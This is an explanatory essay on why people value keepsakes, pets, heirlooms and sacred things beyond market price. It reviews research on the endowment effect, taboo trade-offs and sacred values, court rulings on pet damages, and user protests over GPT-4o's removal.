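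Gjersoe and colleagues attribute the difference to American individualism. They doubt that Indians believe less in contagion, because other studies have found Indian children and adults at least as sensitive to contamination as Americans. Individualism is a reasonable guess, but comparing online volunteers from two countries cannot establish it. The study also concerned famous strangers, so it doesn't show whether Indians care less about their own grandmothers' rings. A culture that puts less emphasis on unique individuals might put more on family.

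The dinosaur bone result may be more important for the theory, because a personal essence that spreads by touch cannot explain it. No admired person had owned the bone, yet participants in both countries valued it far more than a perfect copy. This fits better with the view, which Matthes defends, that people value a connection with the past for its own sake. Expected price may also have raised their valuations, since the researchers had told them what the original was worth.

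### Why keepsakes stay enjoyable

People usually enjoy new possessions less as they get used to them, which psychologists call hedonic adaptation. Yang Yang and Jeff Galak studied whether sentimental value slows this process. In *Sentimental Value and Its Influence on Hedonic Adaptation*, Yang (2015) distinguishes sentimental value, which comes from an object's associations, from the value of the object's features. The Wall Street Journal's *What Economists Fail to See in the Act of Gift-Giving* (2016) reports that the researchers asked people about particular gifts and purchases, following up in some studies over as long as nine months.

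People's enjoyment of Christmas gifts faded more slowly than their enjoyment of things they had bought for themselves at Christmas. This could be because people receive different kinds of things from those they buy, so Yang also ran a study in which the items were the same, and a laboratory experiment that varied an item's sentimental value and followed its owners for up to nine months. The same effect appeared in both. The pleasure people took in an object's features declined over time, but its sentimental value usually did not. The published paper reported seven studies, according to the University of Florida's summary.

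Yang also found that objects with more associations had more sentimental value and that people tired of them more slowly. This supports the association account for personal keepsakes, though not necessarily for celebrities' sweaters. These studies show that sentimental value lasts, at least for months, but none of them offered people a copy, so they don't show whether a replacement could inherit that value. They also suggest a problem with judging possessions soon after purchase, since someone who prefers a better lamp to their grandmother's today may prefer their grandmother's a year later.

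### What owners will pay for a pet

Hood and Bloom's machine copied toys and spoons, not pets, so the evidence about replacing pets comes mostly from what owners spend and say. Owners sometimes spend far more on an animal than a replacement would cost. In one California case, *Kimes v. Grosser* (2011), a man spent about $36,000 on treatment for his cat, which had almost no market value, after someone shot it with a pellet gun.

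Most owners limit what they would spend to save a pet. In a 2010 poll for the Associated Press and Petside.com, 62% of American pet owners said they would very probably pay for treatment if it cost $500, about a third if it cost $2,000, and about a fifth if it cost $5,000. These limits do not show that the other owners would accept a new animal as a replacement, because someone who loves their dog may still have to let it die if they cannot afford treatment.

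In *Monetizing Bowser*, Deven Carlson and colleagues (2019) estimated the value of a statistical dog life at about $10,000. They wanted a figure that governments could use to weigh the costs and benefits of rules that affect dogs' safety. They surveyed American dog owners, asking whether they would buy a hypothetical vaccine that reduced their dog's risk of dying from canine influenza, and varied the price to estimate how much owners would pay for the reduction in risk.

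The calculation adds up what owners would pay for small reductions in risk. Suppose owners would pay $500 on average for a vaccine that reduces their dog's chance of dying by five percentage points. Among 20 dogs, the vaccine would save one on average, and the owners would pay $10,000 in total. American agencies use the same method for people and get about $10 million per life saved.

The result is more useful for regulating pet food than for describing what a dog means to its family. No owner in the survey agreed to lose a particular dog for $10,000, and some might refuse any sum. Even for ordinary goods, owners often ask much more than buyers would pay. The survey also relied on what people said they would spend on a vaccine, without requiring them to buy it.

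### Cloned pets

Cloning comes closest to Hood and Bloom's machine. A clone has almost the same genes as the original animal, but it starts as a newborn with no memory of the family, and it may look different. CC, the first cloned cat, was born in Texas in 2001. Her genetic donor was a calico with orange patches, but CC had none, because coat patterns in calico cats depend partly on chance during development.

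Some owners nevertheless describe the clone as the same animal. In 2004 a Texas woman paid $50,000 for Little Nicky, the first cat cloned for a customer, and said his personality was identical to her dead cat's. But Barbra Streisand, who had her dog Samantha cloned, told *Variety* in 2018 that the two puppies had different personalities, and later wrote that cloning could reproduce a dog's looks but not its soul.

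Ralph Fisher, a Texas rancher, had an unusually gentle bull called Chance that visitors could pose with. After Chance died, scientists at Texas A&M University gave Fisher a clone they had made of the bull. Fisher named it Second Chance and told the radio programme *This American Life* that he saw the old bull in many of its habits. The clone seriously injured him, but he kept hoping it would become as gentle as the original.

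We cannot infer from these stories how most owners would react, because they come from a few people who wanted a pet back badly enough to clone it, and someone who has paid $50,000 has a reason to see a resemblance. But they show that owners can mean different things by a replacement. Little Nicky's owner looked for the same personality and believed she had found it. Streisand loved the new dogs but did not think they were Samantha.

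### What courts award for a dog or an heirloom

When someone negligently kills a pet in the United States, the owner can usually recover only its market value, because the law treats pets as property. For an old mixed-breed dog, that may be almost nothing. The rule assumes that the owner can buy an equivalent with the money, which is reasonable for household goods such as fridges.

Courts recognise that this assumption fails for some objects. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, gives the example of a lost family portrait. Because the owner cannot replace it, a court should consider its special value to the owner, using evidence such as its original cost and condition. But the *Restatement* excludes sentimental value. A judge can check what a portrait cost but has only the owner's word for how much it meant, and the owner has a financial reason to exaggerate.

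Texas makes an exception for heirlooms. In *Brown v. Frontier Theatres* (1963), a fire had destroyed a family's heirlooms, including a wedding veil and a pistol. The Texas Supreme Court held that when an object's main value is sentimental, a court may compensate the owner for that value. In *Strickland v. Medlen* (2013), an animal shelter had mistakenly put down a dog called Avery, who was tagged to be held for his owners. A lower court reasoned that if Texans could recover the sentimental value of an heirloom, they should be able to recover that of a dog, but the Texas Supreme Court refused to allow this.

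The Supreme Court replied that losing a pet's companionship is more like losing a relative than losing a sentimental heirloom. Texas limits companionship claims even for people. Someone whose brother or best friend dies through negligence generally cannot sue for the lost companionship, so it would be odd to allow such a claim for a dog. The court also worried that larger awards would make veterinary care more expensive. Partly because the court likened losing a dog to losing a person, a Texan can in principle recover more for a grandmother's ring than for the family dog.

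Elsewhere, owners can now claim more than they once could, often for treatment rather than grief. In Pumkin's case, the California Court of Appeal held that the owner could seek the reasonable cost of care even though it far exceeded the cat's market value. Similarly, under German law, the cost of treating an injured animal is not disproportionate merely because it considerably exceeds the animal's price. Courts can verify a vet's bill, but this approach does not help owners whose animals die at once.

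A few legislatures have gone further. Tennessee passed a law in 2000 that allows damages, now capped at $5,000, for the loss of a pet's companionship. Since 2003, Swiss judges have been able to consider a pet's emotional value to its owner and the owner's family. A Spanish law that took effect in 2022 includes compensation for moral harm when someone kills or seriously injures a pet. In *DeBlase v. Hill* (2025), a New York trial judge allowed a woman to seek damages for the distress of seeing a car kill the dog she was walking on a lead. The judge treated the dog as immediate family for that purpose, but the decision covers only people who were themselves in danger and does not bind other courts.

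### Users who wanted GPT-4o back

People can also object to losing software when its replacement is better by most measures. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, previously the default model in ChatGPT, from the menu. GPT-5 scored higher on tests of mathematics, coding and other skills. Many users protested, some under the hashtag #Keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored the old model for paying subscribers. Newer models later replaced GPT-5 too. On 13 February 2026 OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT again, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

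Huiqian Lai (2026), in *"Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human"*, analysed 1,482 social media posts from the first protest. Some users had built GPT-4o into their work and complained that the change disrupted it. Others described the model as a companion they had lost. Lai found that the lack of choice helped turn individual complaints into a collective protest about users' rights. Hiroki Naito (2025), in *The GPT-4o Shock*, compared 150 Japanese and English posts from 8 and 9 August. Attachment was considerably more common in the Japanese posts, many of which were about loss, while the English ones had more anger and jokes.

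Both studies examined people who chose to post, so they cannot show how common such attachments were among ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users. Some objections were also about losing a useful tool rather than a relationship, such as those from people who preferred GPT-4o's prose.

GPT-4o also differed from a child's blanket in being a file that OpenAI could copy exactly, and its users were already talking to copies of it on many different machines. They asked for the same model back, but none of them needed it to run on the same computer. A perfect copy would therefore have satisfied them, as it would have satisfied the owner of the plush aubergine. They would not accept a more capable model with a different manner, even though GPT-5 scored higher in mathematics and coding.

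## Why do owners ask more for a thing than buyers will pay?

People ask more than buyers will pay even for things they have owned for only a few minutes. Economists call this the endowment effect. If the granddaughter would not sell her ring for less than 5,000 euros and a stranger would pay 150, some of the 4,850-euro difference could come from this effect, so the difference may overstate what the ring's history means to her.

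### The mug experiments

The best-known evidence comes from *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem* (Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, 1990). In the first experiment, 44 students at Cornell University began by trading tokens. Each token was worth a fixed sum in cash, which differed from student to student. Students marked on a list of prices whether they would trade at each one, and the experimenters worked out the price at which supply met demand. The number of tokens traded was almost exactly what economic theory predicts.

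The experimenters then gave every second student a coffee mug that cost $6 in the campus bookshop. Owners could sell their mugs or take them home. The other students looked at a neighbour's mug and could buy one with their own money. The class went through four rounds of trading, and afterwards the experimenters picked one round at random and carried out only its trades.

The seating plan decided who got a mug, so the people who liked mugs most should have been spread evenly between owners and non-owners. About 11 of the 22 mugs should therefore have been sold in each round, but the four rounds produced only four, one, two and two trades. The median owner wanted $5.25 in every round, while the median buyer offered $2.75 at first and $2.25 after that, so practice did not narrow the gap. The students had traded tokens freely under the same rules, so confusion or the bother of trading cannot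 explain why they sold so few mugs.

Students might still have been haggling by habit, asking high and bidding low to influence the price. In another experiment, a random draw set the price, so no answer could affect it, and a large gap remained. Franciosi and colleagues (1996) note that this experiment did not control for the free mug making sellers slightly richer than buyers.

Kahneman and his co-authors dealt with this by adding a third group, the choosers, who chose between a mug and a sum of money. Sellers had the same options, since both groups would go home with either a mug or cash, but sellers already had the mug.

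| Experiment | Sellers' median | Choosers' median | Buyers' median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random price, 59 students | $5.75 | – | $2.25 |
| With choosers, 77 students | $7.12 | $3.12 | $2.87 |
| With choosers, price tags left on, 117 students | $7.00 | $3.50 | $2.00 |

Choosers valued the mug at about half what sellers asked, so most of the gap came from sellers' reluctance to part with a mug rather than buyers' reluctance to spend money.

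Knetsch had already found a similar reluctance to trade when no money was involved. He gave each student in one class a mug for filling in a questionnaire, then offered to swap it for a bar of Swiss chocolate. A second class received the chocolate first and could swap it for a mug, and a third chose between the two. In the third class, 56% chose the mug. Of the students who started with a mug, 89% kept it, but only 10% of those who started with chocolate swapped it for a mug.

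### Loss aversion

The standard explanation is loss aversion, which means that people give more weight to a loss than to a gain of the same size. Suppose that gaining a mug is worth *v* dollars to someone, and that losing it matters λ times as much, where λ is greater than 1. A chooser, who would gain the mug, will take any sum above *v* instead, while a seller, who would lose it, will want at least λ*v*. In the two experiments with choosers, dividing the sellers' median by the choosers' gives a λ of about 2.3 in one and exactly 2 in the other.

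Loss aversion also explains why the students traded tokens so freely. Kahneman and colleagues point out that someone offered $6 for a $5 note does not feel giving up the note as a loss. A shopkeeper does not feel the sale of stock as a loss either. Kahneman and colleagues also thought that owners would sell readily if they could buy a perfect substitute for less, and that they would be most reluctant to sell things they had bought to use and could not easily replace, such as tickets to a sold-out event.

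The theory was designed to explain why people ask more for something as soon as they own it, though the ring seems an extreme case of the same effect, since nobody can buy another with its history. Kahneman and his co-authors called this an "instant endowment effect". They wrote that sentimental attachment might explain why people are reluctant to part with things they have owned for a long time, but it could not explain their results, because the students had only just received the mugs.

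### Gifts, signals and experienced traders

Plott and Zeiler (2005), in *Asymmetries in Exchange Behavior Incorrectly Interpreted as Evidence of Prospect Theory*, accept that researchers have replicated Knetsch's result many times, but doubt that ownership causes it. A student may think it rude to hand back what looks like a present from the experimenter, guess that the experimenter picked the mug because it is worth more, or copy her neighbours when they raise their hands.

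Plott and Zeiler first reproduced the effect with 129 students, half of whom received mugs and half pens. They told the mug group, "I'm giving you the mug. It is a gift." Of the students given mugs, 84% left with a mug, compared with 28% of those given pens. Plott and Zeiler then changed the procedure for another 139 students. They explained that a coin toss had decided which item to hand out, and told the students only that the items were theirs. Before the students chose, they took those items to the front of the room and handed out the alternatives for inspection. The students chose privately, on forms that did not mention ownership, and the effect disappeared.

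This is strong evidence that the effect depends on the procedure, but it does not rule out loss aversion. Plott and Zeiler changed several things at once, and a student who has handed in her mug and is holding a pen may already feel the pen is partly hers. In a smaller test, they showed students the alternative first and then gave them the item they would own. 71% of mug owners and 64% of pen owners left with a mug, but only 50 students took part, so the test had little chance of detecting a difference.

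If, as they suggest, students kept the mug out of politeness to the person who gave it to them, the experiment measured a weak form of relational value that nobody had intended to study.

The economist John List found the effect in people without trading experience, but experienced traders tended not to show it. They may have learned to see goods as things to resell, or people who become attached to things may be less likely to take up trading. What the owner could get in return also matters. In an experiment that Plott and Zeiler describe, people who had received a bottle of wine were more reluctant to swap it when the other bottle seemed very different.

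A 2014 meta-analysis of 76 studies by Tuba Tunçel and James Hammitt found that, across many kinds of goods, people asked on average a little over three times what they would pay. The gap was smaller for ordinary goods than for things people seldom buy and sell, such as health and the environment. Kahneman and his co-authors suspected that some people demand huge sums for the loss of a public good because they think the deal itself is illegitimate. The endowment effect is common, but its size varies widely. In the classic experiments, mug owners typically ask about twice what buyers offer, and a different procedure can eliminate the reluctance to trade.

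### Owning a thing without having to lose it

Someone selling a mug owns it and stands to lose it, and either fact could raise their price. To separate the two, psychologists gave some buyers a mug and then asked what they would pay for a second, identical one. These buyers offered about as much as sellers asked. Loss aversion cannot easily explain this, since buying a second mug does not involve losing the first. Usefulness cannot easily explain it either, since a second mug should be less useful to someone who already has one. Owning a mug seems to make people like that kind of mug more, even when they don't have to give it up.

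*Ownership Polarization*, a Carnegie Mellon University dissertation, contrasts two of several possible reasons. People generally think well of themselves, and some of that good opinion may spread to their possessions. Alternatively, people may pay more attention to things connected with themselves and remember them better, so owners notice more about a mug than buyers do, even if they have no affection for it.

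Michal Strahilevitz and George Loewenstein reported in 1998 that people valued an object more the longer they had owned it. Something closer to attachment might therefore develop over time, but a mug a student has used for a month still lacks most of what makes the ring important. It doesn't connect the student to anyone else, and an identical mug from the bookshop would usually do just as well.

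### When the object comes from someone close

In *The Limits of Fungibility*, McGraw, Tetlock and Kristel (2003) tested whether relationships affect prices by keeping the object the same and changing how its owner got it. Their four experiments were based on Fiske's four models of relationships. People treated an offer to buy an object as routine if it had been acquired through market pricing, as in an ordinary purchase. The same offer distressed them if the object had been acquired through communal sharing, authority ranking or equality matching, and they asked for erratically high prices. The effects were stronger for equality matching, which governs favours between equals, than for authority ranking.

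One of the experiments involved an estate auction, where everything is openly for sale. *The Price of Friendship* (Johar, 2005) reports that people bid the most for a close relative's possessions and the least for a stranger's. McGraw, Tetlock and Kristel thought that the bidders wanted a memento. Johar suggests that the bidders may instead have wanted to help a relative who needed money, or trusted the relative to have kept things in good condition. Either reason would raise the bid without making the object itself more precious.

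The same experiments found that relationships can affect how people treat money. People spent their income differently depending on its source, so they may not treat even money as fully fungible.

In *Taboo trade-offs, relational framing, and the acceptability of exchanges* (2005), McGraw and Tetlock asked participants what a man called John should do about an offer to buy a pen he had been given as thanks. When the offer crossed the boundaries of a relationship, a substantial proportion said he should not sell the pen at any price. Refusing to sell is a more extreme response than asking double what buyers will pay, and it does not require the pen to be rare or beautiful.

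In that paper's second study, about a watch at a yard sale, people expected to charge a close family friend less than a stranger, and also to pay a friend less. In the third study, about a request from a roommate, an offer of payment confused people more than an offer to return the favour, but they were just as willing to accept it. Johar takes this as a sign that norms about relationships may affect what people say about a deal more than what they do.

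Johar also objects that short written scenarios make the relationship unusually prominent. Participants in the pen study had little other information and were asked what John *should* do, so they may have been giving a moral judgment. People often sell mementoes on eBay. This is a good reason to doubt that everyone who refuses a price in a survey would refuse it in real life, although eBay's records, like other sales records, leave out owners who would never sell.

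### An antique watch in Perth

In *Relational aspects of decisions to sell*, Jefferson and Taplin (2012) tested the idea on a wider public by surveying 378 people in Perth, Western Australia, recruited through primary schools, book clubs, sports clubs and similar groups. Each person imagined owning a "nice antique watch", either won in a raffle or received from someone very close, and gave the lowest price they would accept for it. The watch was free in both cases, so nobody had a cost to recover. The scenarios also varied the watch's market value (100 or 10,000 Australian dollars), the buyer (a friend or a jeweller) and whether some jewellery had come from the same source.

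People also rated how much they agreed with five statements, including that they would feel insulted by the offer. On a scale from −3 to 3, average distress was 0.8 for the gift and −1.0 for the raffle prize. This 1.8-point difference matched what McGraw and Tetlock had found with a watch.

The question about price was harder to answer, and 105 of the 378 people gave no number. Some wrote comments such as "not at any price". In a pilot, a few people had written "0" because they did not want to sell the watch at all, so the researchers added a statement about refusing to sell at any price. In the main survey, 15 people wrote "0" and agreed with that statement as strongly as possible, so the researchers changed their answers to infinity.

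After the researchers interpreted the answers this way, 96% of the people with the raffle prize had a finite price, compared with 58% of those with the gift. An ordinary average doesn't work with infinite prices, so Jefferson and Taplin converted each price to a score. If *r* is the asking price divided by the market value, the score is *r* when *r* is 1 or less, and 2 − 1/*r* when *r* is greater than 1. Someone who asked half the market value scored 0.5, someone who asked double scored 1.5, and someone who refused to sell scored 2. The average score was 0.77 for the raffle prize, equivalent to 77% of the market value, and 1.38 for the gift, equivalent to about 160%.

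About two in five owners refused to sell the gift, and among all the people who named a price, the market value and half of it were common answers. The figure of 160% therefore doesn't mean that a typical owner wanted a premium of 60%. The gift divided people into those who would sell at roughly an ordinary price and those who would not sell. The mug owners' prices had a single peak, and ownership made them somewhat more demanding as a group.

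The source of the watch affected prices more than anything else in the scenario. It raised the score by about the same amount whether the watch was worth $100 or $10,000. Because the score is relative to market value, an equal rise among people who named a price would mean a premium of tens of dollars on the cheap watch and thousands on the expensive one. It would be strange for affection to grow in proportion to the price of the gift. Jefferson and Taplin acknowledge that some people may have started from the market value they had just read and adjusted it.

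Owners who had also received jewellery were no more willing to part with the watch. This is some evidence that one keepsake can't easily replace another from the same person, though owners may have thought of the watch and jewellery as a set.

The effect of the gift on price was similar for young men and young women. It remained strong among older women but almost disappeared among older men. The idea of selling the gift distressed university graduates 2.4 points more than the idea of selling the raffle prize, compared with 0.9 points more among people without a degree. But education did not significantly change the effect of the gift on price. Jefferson and Taplin suggest that people with less money may dislike selling a gift but have more need to do so.

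People also found it more distressing to sell to a friend than to a jeweller, but asked the friend for less. *Epilogue*, a chapter in an online book from Michigan State University, describes a survey of 1,500 farmland owners in Illinois, Michigan and Nebraska. They said they would also charge friends less, at 5.57% below the market price, and relatives 6.78% below.

The participants in Perth made imaginary choices, with no real watch to lose. Jefferson and Taplin argue that any bias this causes should cancel out when they compare scenarios. It would if people exaggerated equally in both, but not if they exaggerated mainly when a scenario mentions someone close to them, as Johar's objection would predict. The size of the difference is therefore less certain than its direction.

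### What the price of a mug can tell us about an heirloom

The mug experiments give a rough idea of how much extra an owner might ask for an ordinary possession. If the granddaughter asked two or three times the stranger's 150 euros, ownership alone could explain her price of 300 to 450 euros, but it is unlikely to explain why she asks 5,000. The remaining 4,550 euros or more would still not be a reliable measure of relational value, because she may also be haggling or may have chosen a large number to make the buyer go away.

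The shop price also limits what people ask for a mug. At Cornell, the median owner asked $5.25 for a mug that the bookshop sold for $6. An owner who asked much more than $6 would be turning down enough money to buy another mug and have some left over. No shop sells the grandmother's ring, so the granddaughter has no shop price to limit what she asks.

Owners who refuse to sell at any price cause a different problem. Suppose ten people each own a watch worth $100. Six would sell for $100, and four would not sell at all. If a researcher leaves out the four, the average asking price is $100, and the watches seem to have no sentimental value. If the four write "0" and the researcher counts it as a price, the average is $60. If they write "a million dollars", it is $400,060. The four owners feel the same in each case, but the average depends almost entirely on how they express their refusal and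 how the researcher treats it. For heirlooms, the share of owners who refuse may therefore be more informative than the average price.

The gap between buyer and seller can also be small when relational value is high. If the granddaughter's cousin loved the same grandmother, he might offer 4,500 euros for the ring, which would shrink the gap to 500 euros even though the ring would matter to two people instead of one. Buyers may also offer a high price for an object with no history. McGraw, Davis and colleagues found in *The price of not putting a price on love* that people buying things for weddings and funerals chose more expensive items, looked less for cheaper ones and were less willing to negotiate. Haggling over a new wedding ring, for example, can feel like putting a price on the marriage.

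An heirloom also may not have a single asking price. Because the ring was her grandmother's, the granddaughter might refuse every offer from a jeweller, sell it to her cousin for less than it would fetch at auction, or give it to her own daughter.

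## What happens when money is offered for something sacred?

Offering money for something sacred can make people angry, and offering more can make them angrier. Fiske and Tetlock (1997), in *Taboo Trade-offs*, imagine an entrepreneur who wants to buy a beautiful old cemetery, including the corpses, and turn it into a horror amusement park with a brothel. She offers $3 million, and then $5 million if she can dig up bodies for use in the park. The extra $2 million does not address people's objections, because they are not about the price. Fiske and Tetlock also note that you would not sell your pet cat to a cannery, even for a good price.

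*The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) defines a sacred value as one that a moral community treats as infinitely or transcendently important, so its members may not compare it with ordinary goods or trade it for them. The value need not be religious. For example, racial equality can be sacred to social democrats, and personal autonomy to radical libertarians.

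In a routine trade-off, people exchange one ordinary thing for another, as when they pay someone to clean the house. In a tragic trade-off, they must choose between two sacred values, as when two dying children need the same liver. In a taboo trade-off, they weigh something sacred against something ordinary, such as a child's life against a hospital's equipment budget. According to Fiske and Tetlock, explicitly making such a comparison in one's head can be a taboo trade-off, even if nobody buys or sells anything.

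Which trade-offs are taboo depends on the culture. Fiske and Tetlock argue that people take offence when someone applies one of Fiske's four models of relationships where their culture applies another. In nineteenth-century West Africa, a man could respectably discuss how many brass rods to exchange for a wife, but asking the price of a millet field would have been bizarre. When the French colonised the Moose, they put prices on so many things that the Moose developed a myth that French parents kept accounts and gave their grown children an itemised bill.

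It also matters whether the object is being bought or sold. A Moose mourner may buy a sheep to offer to the dead, and people will commend him for it. The funeral officiants keep the live animal but must not sell it. When one officiant needed cash and sold some of these animals, everyone feared that he would be punished, perhaps with death. Similarly, you can buy a birthday present but are not supposed to sell one you receive.

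Fiske and Tetlock hypothesized that people react most strongly to a price on something governed by communal sharing, such as a kidney. They expected a weaker reaction where authority ranking applies, as with a bribe, and a still weaker one where equality matching applies, as when a guest offers to pay the host for dinner, which is only tactless. They thought this order might differ between cultures. In Melanesia, for example, people seem to value equality matching above authority ranking, and sometimes above communal sharing.

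### "To compare is to destroy"

People find some comparisons hard only because they have no practice at them. A house hunter, for example, may not know how much extra commuting a third bedroom is worth. Fiske and Tetlock call this cognitive incommensurability, and people aren't embarrassed by it. In constitutive incommensurability, people believe that weighing one value against another undermines it, which Fiske and Tetlock summarize as "to compare is to destroy". They take the idea partly from the philosopher Joseph Raz, who thought it "impoverishing" to weigh a marriage against a higher salary. On this view, refusing to price a friendship is part of being a friend, so someone who works out how much money he would take for his friends disqualifies himself from being one.

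This differs from incomparability, where neither option is better and the two are not equally good. A woman may be certain that her oldest friend matters more than a pay rise. She can rank the two, but she refuses to say how large a rise would change her mind.

The slogan is too strong as a general claim. Fiske and Tetlock point out that people make such trade-offs all the time without saying so. Parents do not spend everything they own on their children's health, and people work evenings they could spend with a spouse, yet their families survive. The trouble starts when someone makes the exchange explicit, and even then it is not obvious what causes the damage. Putting a price on a friendship might weaken it, or might only reveal that it was already weak.

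Because explicit trade-offs offend people, officials who have to make them often hide them. An agency may declare that it would never put a price on life while it decides that a safety rule would cost business too much. Officials also delay the decision or pass it to others. Fiske and Tetlock describe a simulation in which people played drug regulators and considered a banned drug that would kill some patients but save more. Those who had to answer for the decision in public were much keener to postpone it for a year, although the researchers had told them that a safer drug would almost certainly not appear by then. Officials who weigh lives against money, rather than against other lives, have even more reason to keep quiet.

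### The hospital manager who hesitated

In their first experiment, Tetlock and colleagues recruited 127 undergraduates from campus political groups between 1991 and 1994, and classified 90 as liberals, conservatives, Marxist socialists or libertarians. The students judged five routine transactions, such as buying food or paying a lawyer, and nine taboo ones, including selling votes, body organs and the right to adopt orphans. They said whether each should be legal, how it made them feel and what they thought of anyone who would allow it. The researchers combined these answers into a measure of moral outrage, which includes anger, harsh judgements of character and a wish to punish or avoid the offender.

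Average outrage was 4.48 for the taboo trades and 2.68 for the routine ones, on scales from 1 to 7. But libertarians were barely annoyed by the taboo trades, and socialists were more offended than any other group by the routine ones, so even American students did not agree on what money should not buy.

Tetlock and colleagues also looked for moral cleansing, in which people reaffirm a value after something has threatened it. They asked the students how willing they were to campaign against a fictitious ballot measure to legalise the sale of adoption rights. Half answered before they read about the taboo trades and half afterwards. Liberals who answered afterwards were more willing than those who answered first (5.68 vs. 4.35), and so were conservatives (5.46 vs. 4.48). The order made no difference to libertarians, who liked the idea of such sales, or to socialists, who were strongly opposed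 either way.

Tetlock and colleagues predicted this because they think that just thinking about a taboo trade makes people feel contaminated. They acknowledge a simpler explanation, that a list of such trades made the threat of legal baby sales seem more real. The result also comes from only 64 liberals and conservatives, who said what they would do but did not have to do it, so it is weaker evidence than the large difference in outrage.

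In the second experiment, 228 participants read about a hospital manager called Robert. In the taboo version, he could pay $1 million for a liver transplant to save Johnny, aged five, or spend the money on things such as better equipment and higher salaries for doctors. In the tragic version, there was one liver, and he had to choose between Johnny and an equally sick boy of six. Robert either found the decision easy and made it quickly, or found it very difficult and took a long time. The table shows participants' average outrage at him, again on a scale from 1 to 7.

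| Robert's choice | Easy and quick | Difficult and slow |
|---|---|---|
| Johnny or money: saves Johnny | 1.51 | 3.43 |
| Johnny or money: keeps the money | 5.14 | 5.71 |
| Johnny or another boy: saves Johnny | 4.43 | 3.05 |
| Johnny or another boy: saves the other boy | 4.31 | 3.33 |

People thought better of Robert for agonising over a choice between two boys, but worse of him for agonising over a choice between a boy and money, even if he saved the boy. When he hesitated and then paid for the transplant, he provoked about as much outrage as when he thought for a long time and gave the only liver to somebody else. Participants who read the taboo version, in which he weighed a boy against money, were also more willing to volunteer for an organ donation campaign, especially if Robert had taken a long time to decide.

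These reactions do not show that Robert was wrong to keep the money. Better equipment and doctors also save lives, though the story did not mention this, and a hospital that spent $1 million on every child like Johnny might let more children die. The reactions also do not show that thinking about the price damaged anything. A man who struggles to choose between a child and a budget reveals that the budget matters a great deal to him, so observers may have drawn a reasonable conclusion about his character. Because the story always made the difficult decision a slow one too, it is impossible to tell whether people minded the time he took or the temptation he felt.

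### Peace deals with money added

Land is often sacred to one people because of what happened there, whereas a child's life would matter whatever its history. In *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) surveyed people with a direct stake in such land: 601 Jewish Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students. Half of the students identified with Hamas or its smaller ally, Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

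All the participants opposed compromise on these issues. The researchers classed participants as moral absolutists if they would refuse to trade the thing at stake however much their people gained. Of the settlers, 46% were absolutists about the Land of Israel, and 54% of students were absolutists about both Jerusalem and the right of Palestinian refugees to return to their former homes in Israel. More than 80% of the refugees were absolutists about the right of return.

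The researchers randomly gave each person one of three versions of a hypothetical peace deal. In the first version of one deal shown to settlers, Israel would give up 99% of the West Bank to a Palestinian state and would not absorb any refugees. The second version added $1 billion a year from the United States for 100 years. The third offered no money, but the Palestinians would give up their claim to a right of return, which was sacred to them. This concession was meant to be symbolic, since no refugees would come to Israel under any version.

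Among settlers and students who were not absolutists, the extra incentive reduced anger and support for violent opposition, as one would expect of a better offer. Among absolutist settlers, students and refugees, it increased both. The incentive was money in four of the six deals and a life of peace and prosperity in the other two, so people were not reacting only to cash.

Symbolic concessions made absolutists less hostile. When Palestinians made one, the odds that an absolutist settler would express intense support for violence fell by three-quarters. When Israel made one, the odds that an absolutist refugee would report joy at news of a suicide attack fell by almost half. Participants did not think these deals were more likely to succeed, so greater confidence in peace does not seem to explain the change.

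The participants were responding to hypothetical deals, and many might have behaved differently if offered a real treaty. Many of the statistical tests were also one-tailed, so the researchers looked for a difference only in the direction they had predicted. This halves the p-value, the usual measure of how easily chance could produce such a result. Most of the p-values were so small that doubling them would change little. The exception was the evidence that symbolic concessions affected settlers' average support for violence, which was weak even on a one-tailed test, with a p-value of about 0.06.

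People were randomly assigned a deal to read, but whether they were absolutists was not randomly assigned. We can therefore be fairly confident that the incentives made absolutists angrier, but less confident that this was because they held the issue sacred. Absolutists may also have trusted the other side less, for example, and suspected a trick.

Another possibility is that the sums were insultingly small. One deal offered each Palestinian family $1,000 a year for ten years in exchange for sovereignty over East Jerusalem. A different survey counts against this explanation. In 2005, Ginges, Atran and colleagues asked Palestinians about a family that requested compensation after a relative died as what the survey called a martyr (*Psychology out of the Laboratory*, 2011). The family requested 10,000, 100,000 or 1,000,000 Jordanian dinars, and people found larger requests less acceptable.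 But a larger request may also have made the family look greedier.

The same review lists studies in which incentives also backfired among students at Islamic schools in Indonesia, Muslims and Hindus in India, and Iranians who regarded their country's nuclear energy programme as sacred. The effect is therefore not limited to one conflict. Members of the original team worked on at least two of these studies, so more studies by researchers with no stake in the result would be useful.

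### The Black Hills

The Lakota Sioux have refused real money for the Black Hills, which the United States has claimed to own since 1877. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld an award of compensation to the Sioux for the government's taking of the land. Atran and Axelrod (2008), in *Reframing Sacred Values*, describe how the impoverished Lakota angrily resisted offers of hundreds of millions of dollars. The Sioux say their claims to the land are claims to their identity as a people, much as Wendsler Nosie Sr. said of Oak Flat and the Apache.

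This refusal is stronger evidence than a survey answer, because people who badly need the money have gone without it. But it does not show what each member of the nation would choose, since no member can take a share while the nation refuses or stop the nation from accepting.

The refusal might also be a bargaining position. Someone who wanted the land back for ordinary reasons, such as timber or tourism, would also have reason to refuse payment if accepting it seemed to settle the matter. This explanation becomes less plausible the longer poor communities go without the money, though it remains possible. In either case, the refusal leaves open whether the Lakota would accept a different kind of offer, such as the return of part of the land.

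### Are sacred values absolute?

According to Atran and Axelrod, many policymakers think that sacred values are only "pseudo-sacred". People have limited time, money and energy, so anyone with more than one value must limit what they do for each. The people of a town may revere its graveyard, for example, and still argue about how much to spend on mowing it. On this view, people who refuse an offer are holding out for something they want more, such as a better price or glory.

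Atran and Axelrod reply that if every refusal counts as a choice of some greater hidden benefit, the theory fits whatever people do and predicts nothing. A more specific version, that people are holding out for better terms, predicts that better terms should reduce their opposition. But better terms increased opposition among the absolutist settlers and Palestinians.

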